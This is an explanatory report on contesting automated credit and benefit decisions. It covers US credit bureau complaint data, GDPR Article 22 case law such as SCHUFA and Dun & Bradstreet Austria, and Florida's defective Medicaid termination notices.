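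An increase in worthless complaints could lower a bureau's relief rate even if it corrected as many reports as before. If complaints doubled, for example, the rate would halve. Complaints to the CFPB did roughly double from 2024 to 2025, which could account for TransUnion's fall, although they had also nearly doubled the year before, when its rate held steady. Dilution can't account for Experian's fall from nearly 20 percent to under 1 percent, which would have required about twenty times as many complaints. Complaints about Equifax also rose sharply, but the number that ended in relief mostly rose in proportion.

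TransUnion told ProPublica that it now sends third-party complaints to an internal channel if they include too little documentation. Some of the consumers involved may still get their reports corrected, but the public can't check because the bureaus don't publish the results of their internal disputes.

The CFPB's newer figures are more favourable. They show that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's findings. About 5.1 million complaints in 2025 were about the three bureaus. If each bureau received a third of them and Experian granted almost no relief, the other two must have granted it in about 62 percent of cases to reach 2.1 million. The increase helps many people, but not someone whose error is in Experian's files.

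A more serious problem is that the bureaus decide for themselves what to record as relief. The CFPB found that companies used different definitions, and it has issued a new manual to standardise them. In the July 2022 sample, Equifax reported relief in 53 of 8,693 complaints, while the wording of its letters suggested changes in 4,415. At least part of the fall in Experian's reported relief is probably real, because the CFPB's 2025 report shows that Experian's use of administrative responses rose as its relief fell. Companies use these responses to return complaints without dealing with the substance. Experian could also have started labelling its corrections differently in 2025, which someone could check by analysing the text of its letters, as the CFPB did with Equifax's.

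The comparison also covers only three companies, and the consent order was not randomly assigned. ProPublica notes that the order didn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB, so any effect on them was indirect. Experian's rate collapsed while the CFPB was suing it, which suggests that a lawsuit does little if the company expects the regulator to lose interest. The earlier fall and recovery strengthen the case for enforcement, because relief rose after the regulator applied pressure and fell at two of the three bureaus after it eased that pressure. But the 2022 recovery also came with more individual replies, so better explanations of what the bureau had done may have contributed.

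Complaining through the CFPB is getting harder. In early 2026 the agency added notices to tell people to dispute errors with the credit bureaus first and to warn them that their complaints might otherwise be ignored. This may reduce mass filing, but it also sends people back to the bureaus' own dispute process, whose results are not published.

### Changes to guidance and grounds for challenge

The CFPB has also withdrawn its guidance on explaining credit denials when lenders use AI. A 2022 circular said lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons, however complex their models were. A 2023 circular added that they couldn't choose the closest reason on the sample form if it didn't reflect the real one. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the 2022 circular lapsed on May 12, 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy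 Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular as withdrawn too, along with one on how credit bureaus should investigate disputes.

The withdrawal didn't change the law. The circulars interpreted duties under ECOA and Regulation B, which both still require specific reasons. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out that the CFPB didn't question the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. The CFPB withdrew them because it no longer wanted to issue guidance in general, and it left open reinstating some. NCLC (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court. But lenders now have less reason to expect the CFPB to act on that interpretation.

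A change to Regulation B in April 2026 matters more, because it removes a ground for challenging a refusal. Under the old version, a lender could break the law through disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking rule that hit a protected group harder, even if it didn't mean to discriminate. To defend the rule, the lender had to show a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) explains that under the new version, effective July 21, 2026, a claim requires intentional discrimination. Neutral criteria can still support a claim if the lender designed or applied them as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race, in order to favour or disadvantage people.

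The section on adverse action notices stayed the same. If a lender now refuses someone credit and truthfully gives the default rate at their college as the reason, the letter is as informative as it would have been a year earlier. But it is less useful, because the applicant can no longer argue under Regulation B that the factor unjustifiably harms Black applicants without having to show that the lender intended to discriminate.

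Courts may still reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the new rule struck down. Some states, including Massachusetts, also have strong credit discrimination laws. The federal Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, so Aisha could bring one if she thought her bank's debt limit was discriminatory. She would need approval rates for different groups of applicants, which an adverse action notice doesn't include.

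## Automated decisions under European data protection law

European data protection law gives people a right to contest an automated decision with the organisation that made it, but only if the decision meets several conditions. They usually have to ask for the reasons behind it. American lenders have to explain a refusal, but the person they refused has no general right to a new decision.

### How Articles 15 and 22 fit together

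Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The prohibition applies even if the person never objects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision apply when the organisation relies on contract or consent. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Someone refused a state benefit may therefore have different rights from someone refused a loan.

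Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to an automated decision may also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The organisation normally has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complicated.

If Aisha's bank were in Vienna, the copy of her data would help her more than the logic. She would see the $400 car loan payment and could demand a correction without having to prove that a computer had refused her. This is close to what Huang and Grote recommend, except that the bank wouldn't have to show her the data until she asked. The bank also wouldn't have to rerun her application just because it had corrected her file, and she would need Article 22 for that.

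### Decisions with a human in the loop

The easiest way for an organisation to avoid Article 22 is to involve an employee. If someone at the bank really weighs Aisha's application and can approve it, the decision isn't solely automated. She then can't use Article 22 to contest it, and the bank can argue that it doesn't have to explain the logic behind it either. European regulators try to prevent token involvement by requiring in their guidelines that the employee have the authority and competence to change the result, but an applicant can't see what the employee does.

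Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested this condition in the Amsterdam courts. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had effectively fired them. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's claim that employees in Kraków had made the decisions, so Article 22 didn't apply. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

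The appeal court ordered Uber to explain the closures and to disclose how its systems allocated rides and set fares. It ordered Ola to disclose information about drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles. The companies could not cite trade secrets to withhold all of this information. The District Court had earlier ordered Ola to explain automated deductions from drivers' earnings.

These orders entitled the drivers to information but did not restore their accounts or lost pay. Uber was slow to provide the information, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the required explanations. The penalties don't show that closing the accounts was wrong.

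In February 2021 the District Court ordered Uber to restore the accounts of six other drivers and pay them compensation. Uber hadn't appeared in court, so the drivers won by default, without any explanation of the software. Uber said it hadn't known about the case and would fight the judgment. The order shows that a court can use Article 22 to reverse a decision, but it is poor evidence that drivers would win against a company that defended itself.

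### When a credit score counts as a decision

In many credit refusals, a credit agency calculates a score and a lender acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court documents as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020.

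The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a credit-scoring case in December 2023. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* sets out the three conditions the court applied: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that calculating a score can itself be the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score also met the condition of a significant effect.

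The ruling closed a gap in the law. If the court had found that only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender couldn't have given her one. The ruling also means that a bank employee's involvement doesn't always keep a decision outside Article 22. Noguera notes that companies had assumed a human at the last step was enough, even if that person relied heavily on a score.

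Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, points out that the ruling doesn't settle when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove this. A lender might say that it also considers income and length of employment. Testing that claim would require knowing how often the lender approves people with low scores, and an individual applicant doesn't have those figures.

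OQ seems to have gained little directly. SCHUFA told the court that it had already deleted the disputed score, which isn't the same as recalculating it. The judgment records no new decision on her loan.

In Austria, the burden of proof has since become a serious obstacle. In April 2021, a man asked a credit agency for information, two years after a mail-order company had looked up his score. Such companies use scores to decide who may pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority and a lower court both ruled that the agency owed him an explanation of the logic. But in June 2026 the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned the ruling because the possibility of harm wasn't enough and the lower court hadn't established that any specific decision had significantly affected him.

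He may still win, because the lower court can look for such a decision when it hears the case again. The requirement makes some sense, since nobody can contest a decision that never happened. But people must have been refused to get an explanation, and they may need that explanation to find out whether the score led to the refusal. An American adverse action notice avoids this problem because the lender has to name the credit bureau whose report it used.

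### From a €10 phone contract to the Court of Justice

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a woman known as CK a contract, or to extend one, at €10 a month after an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The assessment was made by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode. The judgment records what followed, and the reference from the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, gives the date when the city refused to help her.

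- **Before October 2019:** CK complains to the Austrian data protection authority, which orders the agency to explain the logic. The agency goes to court, citing trade secrets.
- **23 October 2019:** The Federal Administrative Court rules that the agency has broken the law. The ruling becomes final.
- **13 January 2020:** The City of Vienna, which is responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejects CK's request to do so. It considers the agency's explanation good enough, although the agency has added nothing since the ruling.
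- **11 February 2022:** Vienna's administrative court, where CK has challenged the city's refusal, asks the CJEU what the agency has to disclose.
- **8 December 2022:** The CJEU puts the case on hold until it has decided the SCHUFA case.
- **14 February 2024:** The case resumes.
- **27 February 2025:** The CJEU gives its judgment.

CK therefore waited more than five years after a final court ruling in her favour to learn what that ruling entitled her to. Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) suspended another case until the CJEU had answered. That case was a complaint that the data protection authority had failed to reach a decision.

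The information CK had received also appeared to be false. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit. Yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed enough information to check the agency's account: her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply other scores it had calculated by the same rule over one year.

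The CJEU didn't adopt this list. It held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result, mainly so that she could contest the decision. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't follow them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

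That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, so Rosa's lender might meet the standard with the sentence about her debt, without revealing its mistake about her income. The court dealt with wrong data separately, under the general right of access, which lets people check the accuracy of their data. Rosa should therefore ask for her data as well as the logic behind the decision.

A counterfactual also doesn't help someone who suspects that the explanation is untrue. CK noticed the contradiction because the agency had disclosed a favourable score, yet its assessment had led the operator to refuse her. If the agency had sent her a plausible but false reason, she couldn't have known. The CJEU required the agency to explain the difference between the score it had disclosed and the assessment it had sent the operator. That requirement made sense in CK's case, but it depends on someone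 having already found the discrepancy.

Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, ask whether the ruling makes credit scoring more transparent. The answer probably depends on trade secrets. An Austrian law generally denied people access if granting it would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. As the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen explains, the Austrian provision has not been repealed, but authorities and courts may no longer apply it. Twelve days after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the credit agencies' trade body to tell its members about the ruling.

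*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls this a first step, since consumers still can't get the weights directly. The arrangement does let someone independent check whether an explanation is true. But the official who sees the formula doesn't know whether CK has really missed a payment, and CK may not see the formula. This hardly matters if the error is in the input, because she can check her own data. If the error is in the model, though, someone has to combine what CK knows about her payments with what the official knows about the formula.

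No public record seems to show what the agency finally told CK. The CJEU doesn't decide the underlying dispute (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so the case went back to Vienna. Even a complete victory there would have given her only an explanation, because the case was about enforcing her right to information and the phone contract was no longer at stake.

### A refusal within a minute

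In a later Austrian case, a man's credit score changed after an energy supplier rejected him. In October 2023 he applied through an agent for an electricity and gas contract with Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The supplier had automatically looked up his score at the credit agency KSV1870. According to his complaint, the score was 403, on a scale where higher numbers mean greater risk. The supplier's letters indicate that it rejected everyone with a score of 400 or more.

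The rejection gave KSV1870 as the contact for any questions, but KSV1870 told him that any decision was up to its customers. The supplier later referred him back to KSV1870's list of variables. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that neither company had properly explained the logic, but by then he had already got his score improved without an explanation. In February 2024 he wrote to KSV1870 that he would go to court to have any wrong or incomplete data corrected. KSV1870 treated this as a request for correction, had someone review the score by hand and improved it.

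According to *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, the Austrian privacy group noyb's account of the complaint it filed for him, the new score would have been good enough for a contract. This suggests the first score was wrong but doesn't prove it, since KSV1870 may have had newer data or may have wanted to avoid a lawsuit over four points.

In either case the correction came too late. The supplier offered him a contract in January 2024, twelve weeks after refusing him, but at a worse rate. By then he had signed with a competitor, at a higher price than the contract he had originally applied for. The supplier argued that the refusal couldn't have affected him significantly because he had found another contract. The authority disagreed, because he had lost time and money and because household energy is a basic need.

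The authority also had no trouble deciding that the refusal was solely automated, because nobody can check an application, query a database, make a decision and write to the applicant in one minute. There would have been less evidence of automation if the supplier had waited until the next morning to reply.

Even so, the authority ruled that the supplier had not broken Article 22, because automation was necessary for the contract. The authority accepted that the supplier could not manually check all of the 6,000 to 10,000 applications it received each month. At half an hour each, 6,000 applications would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees.

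This reasoning is open to question, because employees would only need to check the refusals. If the supplier refused one applicant in ten, checking the refusals would take 300 hours a month, or about two employees' work. The authority's approach makes it easy for any large company to rely on the contract exception, and leaves people to contest mistakes afterwards.

The man's right to contest the decision didn't help him much either. The authority found that the supplier had respected this right because he had been able to put his case and had received an offer in return, even though the offer was worse than the original contract and he could no longer use it. Article 22 entitled him to have his application reconsidered, but it didn't guarantee that the supplier would make up for the loss.

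KSV1870 had neither a contract with him nor his consent, and no law authorised its automated decision. The authority banned it from calculating scores about him for automated decisions unless he agrees. It also gave both companies four weeks to explain, in terms an average person can understand, which of his data went into the score, how much each input mattered and how the score could affect a contract. The authority's decision wasn't final when noyb (2025) announced it in September 2025, and noyb expected the companies to appeal.

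He completed the first four of the five stages from notice to repair without an adequate explanation. He read the notice, suspected an error, complained and got a better score, but he did not reach the last stage, which was to recover what he had lost. A faster review would have helped him more than a clearer account of the logic. The explanation might matter more to someone less willing to threaten a lawsuit.

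### Fines, access requests and a new score

Published disputes give a skewed picture because they mostly involve companies that refused to explain their decisions. When a bank reads a customer's complaint and approves the card, there is no court ruling. Regulators could count such cases, but there seem to be no European figures on how many people use Article 22 to contest a decision, or how many succeed.

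Regulators' published decisions concern companies' conduct. In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over a credit card application. The bank's system had rejected a customer with a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring method. The commissioner concluded that he couldn't meaningfully challenge the decision without knowing the reasons in his own case. The bank admitted the violation and changed its procedures, but the commissioner did not report a new decision on the customer's application.

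In a similar case that followed, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its system had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit and the company had not properly answered their requests for reasons. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* lists this case and the KSV1870 ban as examples of regulators putting the SCHUFA ruling into practice in 2025. This fine, too, was for the missing explanations. It may well make banks answer such requests more carefully, but it isn't evidence that the rejected customers got their cards.

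European data protection authorities rarely impose fines. The group noyb calculated in January 2025 that about 1.3 percent of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Most of those cases had nothing to do with automated decisions, so the figure is a better guide to a company's general risk of being fined than to its risk under Article 22.

For *Explaining automated decision-making*, Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) tested the right to an explanation by recruiting insurance customers in five European countries to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. The answers were incomplete. The researchers also found that the language versions of the GDPR differ in ways that could lead companies to interpret it differently. The CJEU faced the same problem in CK's case. The Dutch word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" and the Romanian one to "relevant", and the court decided that all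 the meanings apply together. The insurance study tested what companies disclose, so it can't show whether anybody got a lower premium.

SCHUFA's response to the criticism could help more people than any of these rulings. It announced a new score for 2026, which simply adds up points for twelve published criteria and runs from 100 to 999. People can see how many points they received for each criterion, such as the age of their oldest bank contract or credit card. Someone who has had a credit card for fifteen years but gets the points for a new one would know that an entry is missing, because the criteria are facts that people know about themselves.

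The points in a published score may not explain a refusal, however, because a lender may combine the score with its own information or use a different score. No study seems to have measured whether the new score has led to more corrections or reversed refusals. SCHUFA could fairly easily measure the effect on corrections by comparing correction requests before and after the change and recording how many of them raised the score. Lenders would have to supply the data on reversed refusals.

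### The law in December 2026

Article 22 has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would have turned the prohibition into a list of permitted cases. It would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could make the same decision. In practice, the Austrian authority had already largely allowed this when it accepted the energy supplier's argument about volume.

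The member states resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the network of digital rights groups EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop them. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations on the final text can start only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position.

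The Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. This could matter more for challenges than the change to Article 22, because people often want their data to win a dispute about something else. Uber drivers, for example, used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A European Trade Union Institute study, described in Turki's report in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

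Article 86 of the AI Act could help people like Aisha even if an employee made the final decision, since it covers high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. But it gives them a right only to an explanation, so anyone who wants the decision reversed has to rely on another law.

It is also unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a compromise text that postponed certain duties for systems of this type to 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that the delay affects only the technical requirements for the systems, not the right to an explanation. A lender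 could reply that the right makes no sense until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. Until a court decides, relying on Article 86 before December 2027 would be unwise.

The United Kingdom now has more permissive rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions without human involvement. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so approving a decision without reviewing it should not count as involvement. For someone refused a loan, the change is probably small, because lenders could already rely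 on the contract exception.

The strongest new rights belong to people who work through online platforms. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written answer within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation.

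The directive requires platforms to give the reasons without being asked, which Article 15 does not, and to repair the harm, which Article 22 does not. The Uber drivers spent years in court and secured neither the reasons nor a repair of the harm in the cases that Uber contested. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is no evidence yet of how many workers will get their accounts back.

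## Benefit notices in American courts

American courts have enforced the constitutional duty to give notice and a hearing when agencies use software to decide who qualifies for benefits. Some of the most detailed evidence concerns Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which states run under federal rules. In Florida, the notices left out facts that parents could easily have checked. In Idaho and Arkansas, the formulas themselves had faults that people could identify only through lawsuits.

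### Why a notice must give reasons

In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), a case about a trust fund, the US Supreme Court held that notice of a legal proceeding must give people a real chance to object. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) applied this principle to welfare, requiring New York to tell recipients in detail why it meant to stop their payments and to offer them a hearing first. A hearing doesn't help people much if they don't know what they have to disprove. The National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group that represented the Florida families, argued in court that a notice should let people find and correct errors, or plan for losing their coverage.

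The central dispute in the Florida case was how much detail this requires. The state argued that a notice need not include the facts of a person's case or explain the law, according to *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), a fact sheet from the Florida Health Justice Project, the other group that represented the families. In the state's view, the law presumes that people know the rules, and anyone who wants more information can phone. The families' *Answer Brief* (2026) defended a stricter standard, that a notice must let people judge whether the decision is accurate. "Your income is too high" fails that standard because nobody can check it without knowing what income the state counted and what the limit was.

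### How Florida's system chose the reasons

During the pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep people on Medicaid even if their income rose. When this policy ended, Florida rechecked the eligibility of more than four million people between April 2023 and March 2024. *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Chianne D. v. Harris*, describes how the state produced its termination notices.

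A case worker enters a family's details, and a computer system from 1991 decides whether each person qualifies. If the family's income is over the limit, the system checks whether the person qualifies for a different programme, Medically Needy, which pays nothing until the month's medical bills reach a set amount. If the programme's threshold is $600, a family with an income of $3,400 a month must run up $2,800 in bills every month before coverage starts.

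While setting up this second programme, the system deleted the screen that showed how it had calculated the result for full Medicaid. It also deleted the reason code for "Your household income is too high to qualify for this program." The case worker was supposed to enter the code again by hand, but often entered a different one. Florida had 86 codes for telling people that they didn't qualify for Medicaid, and it let workers use several unsuitable ones for people whose income was too high:

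- "You are receiving the same type of assistance from another program."
- A sentence telling people that they or someone in their household "remain eligible for Medicaid under a different Medicaid coverage group".
- "Eligibility requirements not met."

The first two reasons are worse than none, because a mother who reads that her child remains eligible has no cause to appeal and may not find out that the coverage has ended until a clinic turns them away. Several of the state's own officials testified that Medically Needy was not the same type of assistance as full Medicaid.

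Case workers had targets of 400 to 600 cases a month and little training on the codes. They didn't see the notices before the system sent them, and nobody regularly checked whether the codes were right. One senior official said that workers sometimes entered familiar codes out of habit.

The notice could also list relatives whose coverage wasn't ending, and it didn't identify whose eligibility the state had tested. The legal citation for excess income was to a rule about cash assistance, and some notices had a row of X's where the citation should have been. Florida reworded several codes in December 2023, but one new version gave the reason as "income and/or a change in your household circumstances". When asked how people could tell which requirement they no longer met, the official said they "wouldn't be able to know".

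### Mistakes that parents could have spotted

The state's calculation could be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a state worker mistyping a figure, using old information or choosing the wrong pay period. For example, someone paid $1,500 twice a month earns $3,000 a month. If the state worker records the pay as $1,500 every two weeks, the monthly figure becomes 1,500 × 26 ÷ 12 = $3,250, which could put the family over the income limit.

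Parents know how often they get paid and how many people are in their family, but the notices didn't give the income or household size the state had used. Even a Medicaid policy employee couldn't work these out from a notice. When he was shown one that listed seven people, he guessed that the state had counted seven. The file showed that it had counted six, and he agreed that the right number was eight.

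Four mothers testified at the trial. Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), in *Case Explainer*, a summary by lawyers at the National Health Law Program, describe what happened to them:

- Jennifer V. learned from a medical provider that her one-year-old daughter was about to lose coverage. She waited on hold for over an hour without reaching anyone. Only after the family found lawyers did they understand that the state might have left some of them out of its household count. The state later made the same mistake again.
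- Chianne D. had a newborn and a toddler with cystic fibrosis. She made hours of calls about her daughter's coverage, and learned that she was still eligible herself only after she had a lawyer.
- Kimber Taylor's notice gave no reason. The call centre told her that she earned too much, and she believed it. In fact, she and her newborn son were entitled to stay on Medicaid whatever she earned, because Florida covers mothers for a year after a pregnancy and babies for a fixed period.
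- Lily Mezquita's family wrongly lost coverage at least four times in about a year. She had to ask for time off work to wait on hold, and still got wrong answers.

Jennifer V.'s case is the clearest evidence that a better explanation could have helped, since one line giving the household size would have shown her the mistake. Taylor, however, needed to know that the income limit didn't apply to her. A notice that correctly stated her income and the limit might have made her even more convinced that the state was right.

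The state replied that four errors in four million cases proved little. But after hearing extensive testimony about how the state decided eligibility, the court found a significant risk of error throughout the process. Neither argument establishes an error rate, because that would require a random audit of the terminations.

The state's suggestion that people could phone for details also failed. The call centre received between 1.6 and 2.5 million calls a month and had 521 front-line staff at the time of the trial. Avery and colleagues report that it blocked 54 percent of calls. The online accounts didn't show the income the state had used either. People could look up the income limits in a public table, but its "family size" column didn't refer to the actual size of a family. The judge understood the table only after hearing a lot of testimony about it.

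### A defective notice and a better one

The January 2026 ruling requires Florida to state clearly whose coverage is ending and why. For people over the income limit, the notice must include the household size, the income counted, the limit and the type of coverage.

Suppose Florida reviews the coverage of Leo, an eight-year-old who lives with his parents and baby sister. The state's file leaves out the baby. The family's income is $3,400 a month. In this invented example, the limit is $3,000 for a household of three and $3,600 for a household of four, so Leo still qualifies. The defective notice uses wording and omissions from Florida's old notices.

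| Line | Defective notice | Notice that meets the order |
|---|---|---|
| Whose coverage ends | Leo and both parents, although the parents weren't enrolled | "Leo's Medicaid will end on May 31." |
| Type of coverage | "Medicaid" | "Medicaid for children aged 6 to 18" |
| Reason | "You are receiving the same type of assistance from another program." | "Your household's income is above the limit for Leo's coverage." |
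| Household counted | Nothing | "3 people" |
| Income used | Nothing | "$3,400 a month" |
| Limit applied | Nothing | "$3,000 a month for a household of 3" |
| How to appeal | An offer of a hearing, with a warning that "you will be responsible to repay any benefits" if you lose | "Ask for a hearing online, by email or by post. You can ask to keep Leo's Medicaid until the hearing decision." |
| When to appeal | "Within 90 days" | "By July 30" |

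Leo's mother can see from the second notice that the state counted one person too few. If she looks up the limit for four people, she will also see that Leo lost his coverage because of the mistake. She doesn't need to know how the computer system works or why the state chose its formula. The first notice gives her nothing to dispute, and she may conclude from it that Leo is still covered.

State of Florida (2023), a brief from early in the case, pointed out that the old notices offered a hearing and gave the 90-day deadline. So the main problem was that people had no way to tell whether they should appeal. The warning about repayment was also false. Florida changed "will" to "may" in the warning after the families sued, and in April 2024 it explained the few situations in which someone might have to repay.

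Even the better notice can leave some errors undetected. When Florida counts a parent's income, it must deduct some costs, such as health insurance premiums taken from wages before tax, but its wage database records gross pay. If the state omits the deduction, the figure on the notice will match the parent's gross pay and look correct. Until December 2023, the application form didn't ask about these deductions. A line such as "Deductions from your pay: $0" would help parents notice the omission.

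### Whether the new notices led to appeals

The case eventually covered nearly 500,000 people, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Medicaid notice battle heads to federal appeals court*. The ruling barred Florida from ending their Medicaid because of income until it fixed the notices. It also required the state to send corrected notices to people who had already lost coverage and hadn't regained it. The state also had to offer them a new chance for a hearing, coverage until the hearing was over, and possible payment of past medical bills if the state had made a mistake, according to the Project's *Florida Medicaid Class Action* (2026).

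In its *Defendants’ First Monthly Status Report* (2026), the state gave the results up to July 31, after the 90 days for requesting a hearing had ended:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests for a hearing | 2,270 |
| People who got Medicaid back while they waited | 18 |
| Requests resolved | 1,860 |
| Hearings held | 42 |

At least 1,818 of the resolved requests ended without a hearing. The state may have admitted a mistake in some of these cases, and in others the person may have withdrawn or missed a step. The court hadn't asked the state to report how many people won, so nobody can tell how many errors the notices helped to correct.

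The appeal rate is also unknown, because the state didn't report how many corrected notices it sent. About 2.3 percent of recipients asked for a hearing if it sent 100,000, or about 0.8 percent if it sent 300,000. Either rate would be low, but some people had lost coverage three years earlier and may since have moved or found other insurance, and many probably did earn too much to qualify.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because people received the household size and income together with news of a court victory, a new deadline and a chance to recover old medical costs.

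The ruling also contains some evidence about what makes people appeal. In April 2024, Florida added instructions to its notices for requesting a faster hearing in urgent medical cases. The appeals office had been receiving one or two such requests a month, and by the trial that summer it was receiving up to about ten a week. The instructions may not account for the whole rise, because Florida also corrected the repayment warning and let people file online or by email. Some of these people might otherwise have requested an ordinary hearing. None of the changes explained why anyone had lost coverage.

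### What the court order did for everyone else

The court order had a much wider effect than the appeals. In its *Defendants’ Notice of Compliance* (2026), Florida reported that it had suspended all income-based terminations of family Medicaid from February 23, 2026, until new notices were ready. Families kept their coverage without having to read a letter, spot an error or file anything. But the suspension also covered people whose income really was too high, so the number who kept coverage doesn't show how many mistakes were corrected. Oregon had taken a similar step in November 2023, when it restored medical benefits to some people over its financial limits and paused further closures while it improved its notices.

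Florida had planned to replace its notices in the sixth year of a $183 million computer project. Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* that the change took only months once the court ordered it. The state also appealed. At the hearing in August, Judge Adalberto Jordan said, "This is pretty bad," according to Sexton (2026) in *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination letters*.

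On November 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the ruling and left the order in force. Venkatasubban (2026), in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, reports that the order requires Florida to give people the figures behind an income decision before it ends their coverage. The families won because the notices denied them a fair chance to object. They didn't have to prove how many people would have appealed successfully with better notices.

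Lawyers in Florida did two things that a clear notice could not have done. They questioned officials under oath, which revealed that the system was deleting its own calculations and that the state permitted misleading codes. They also sued on behalf of everyone affected, so the court could stop the terminations all at once. But a notice that gave Jennifer V. the one missing number could have done part of what the lawyers did for her.

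### A secret formula in Idaho

Idaho sets a yearly budget for the Medicaid services of each adult with a developmental disability. When the state's formula cut many of these budgets, people asked why. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, and *K.W. v. Armstrong* became a class action for about 4,000 people.

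In the first victory, the federal district court blocked the cuts because the notices didn't tell people why their budgets had fallen. In 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the order, which restored more than $16 million in services. At that point nobody had shown that any particular budget was wrong. As in Florida, the state's failure to explain was itself a reason for a court to protect everyone affected.

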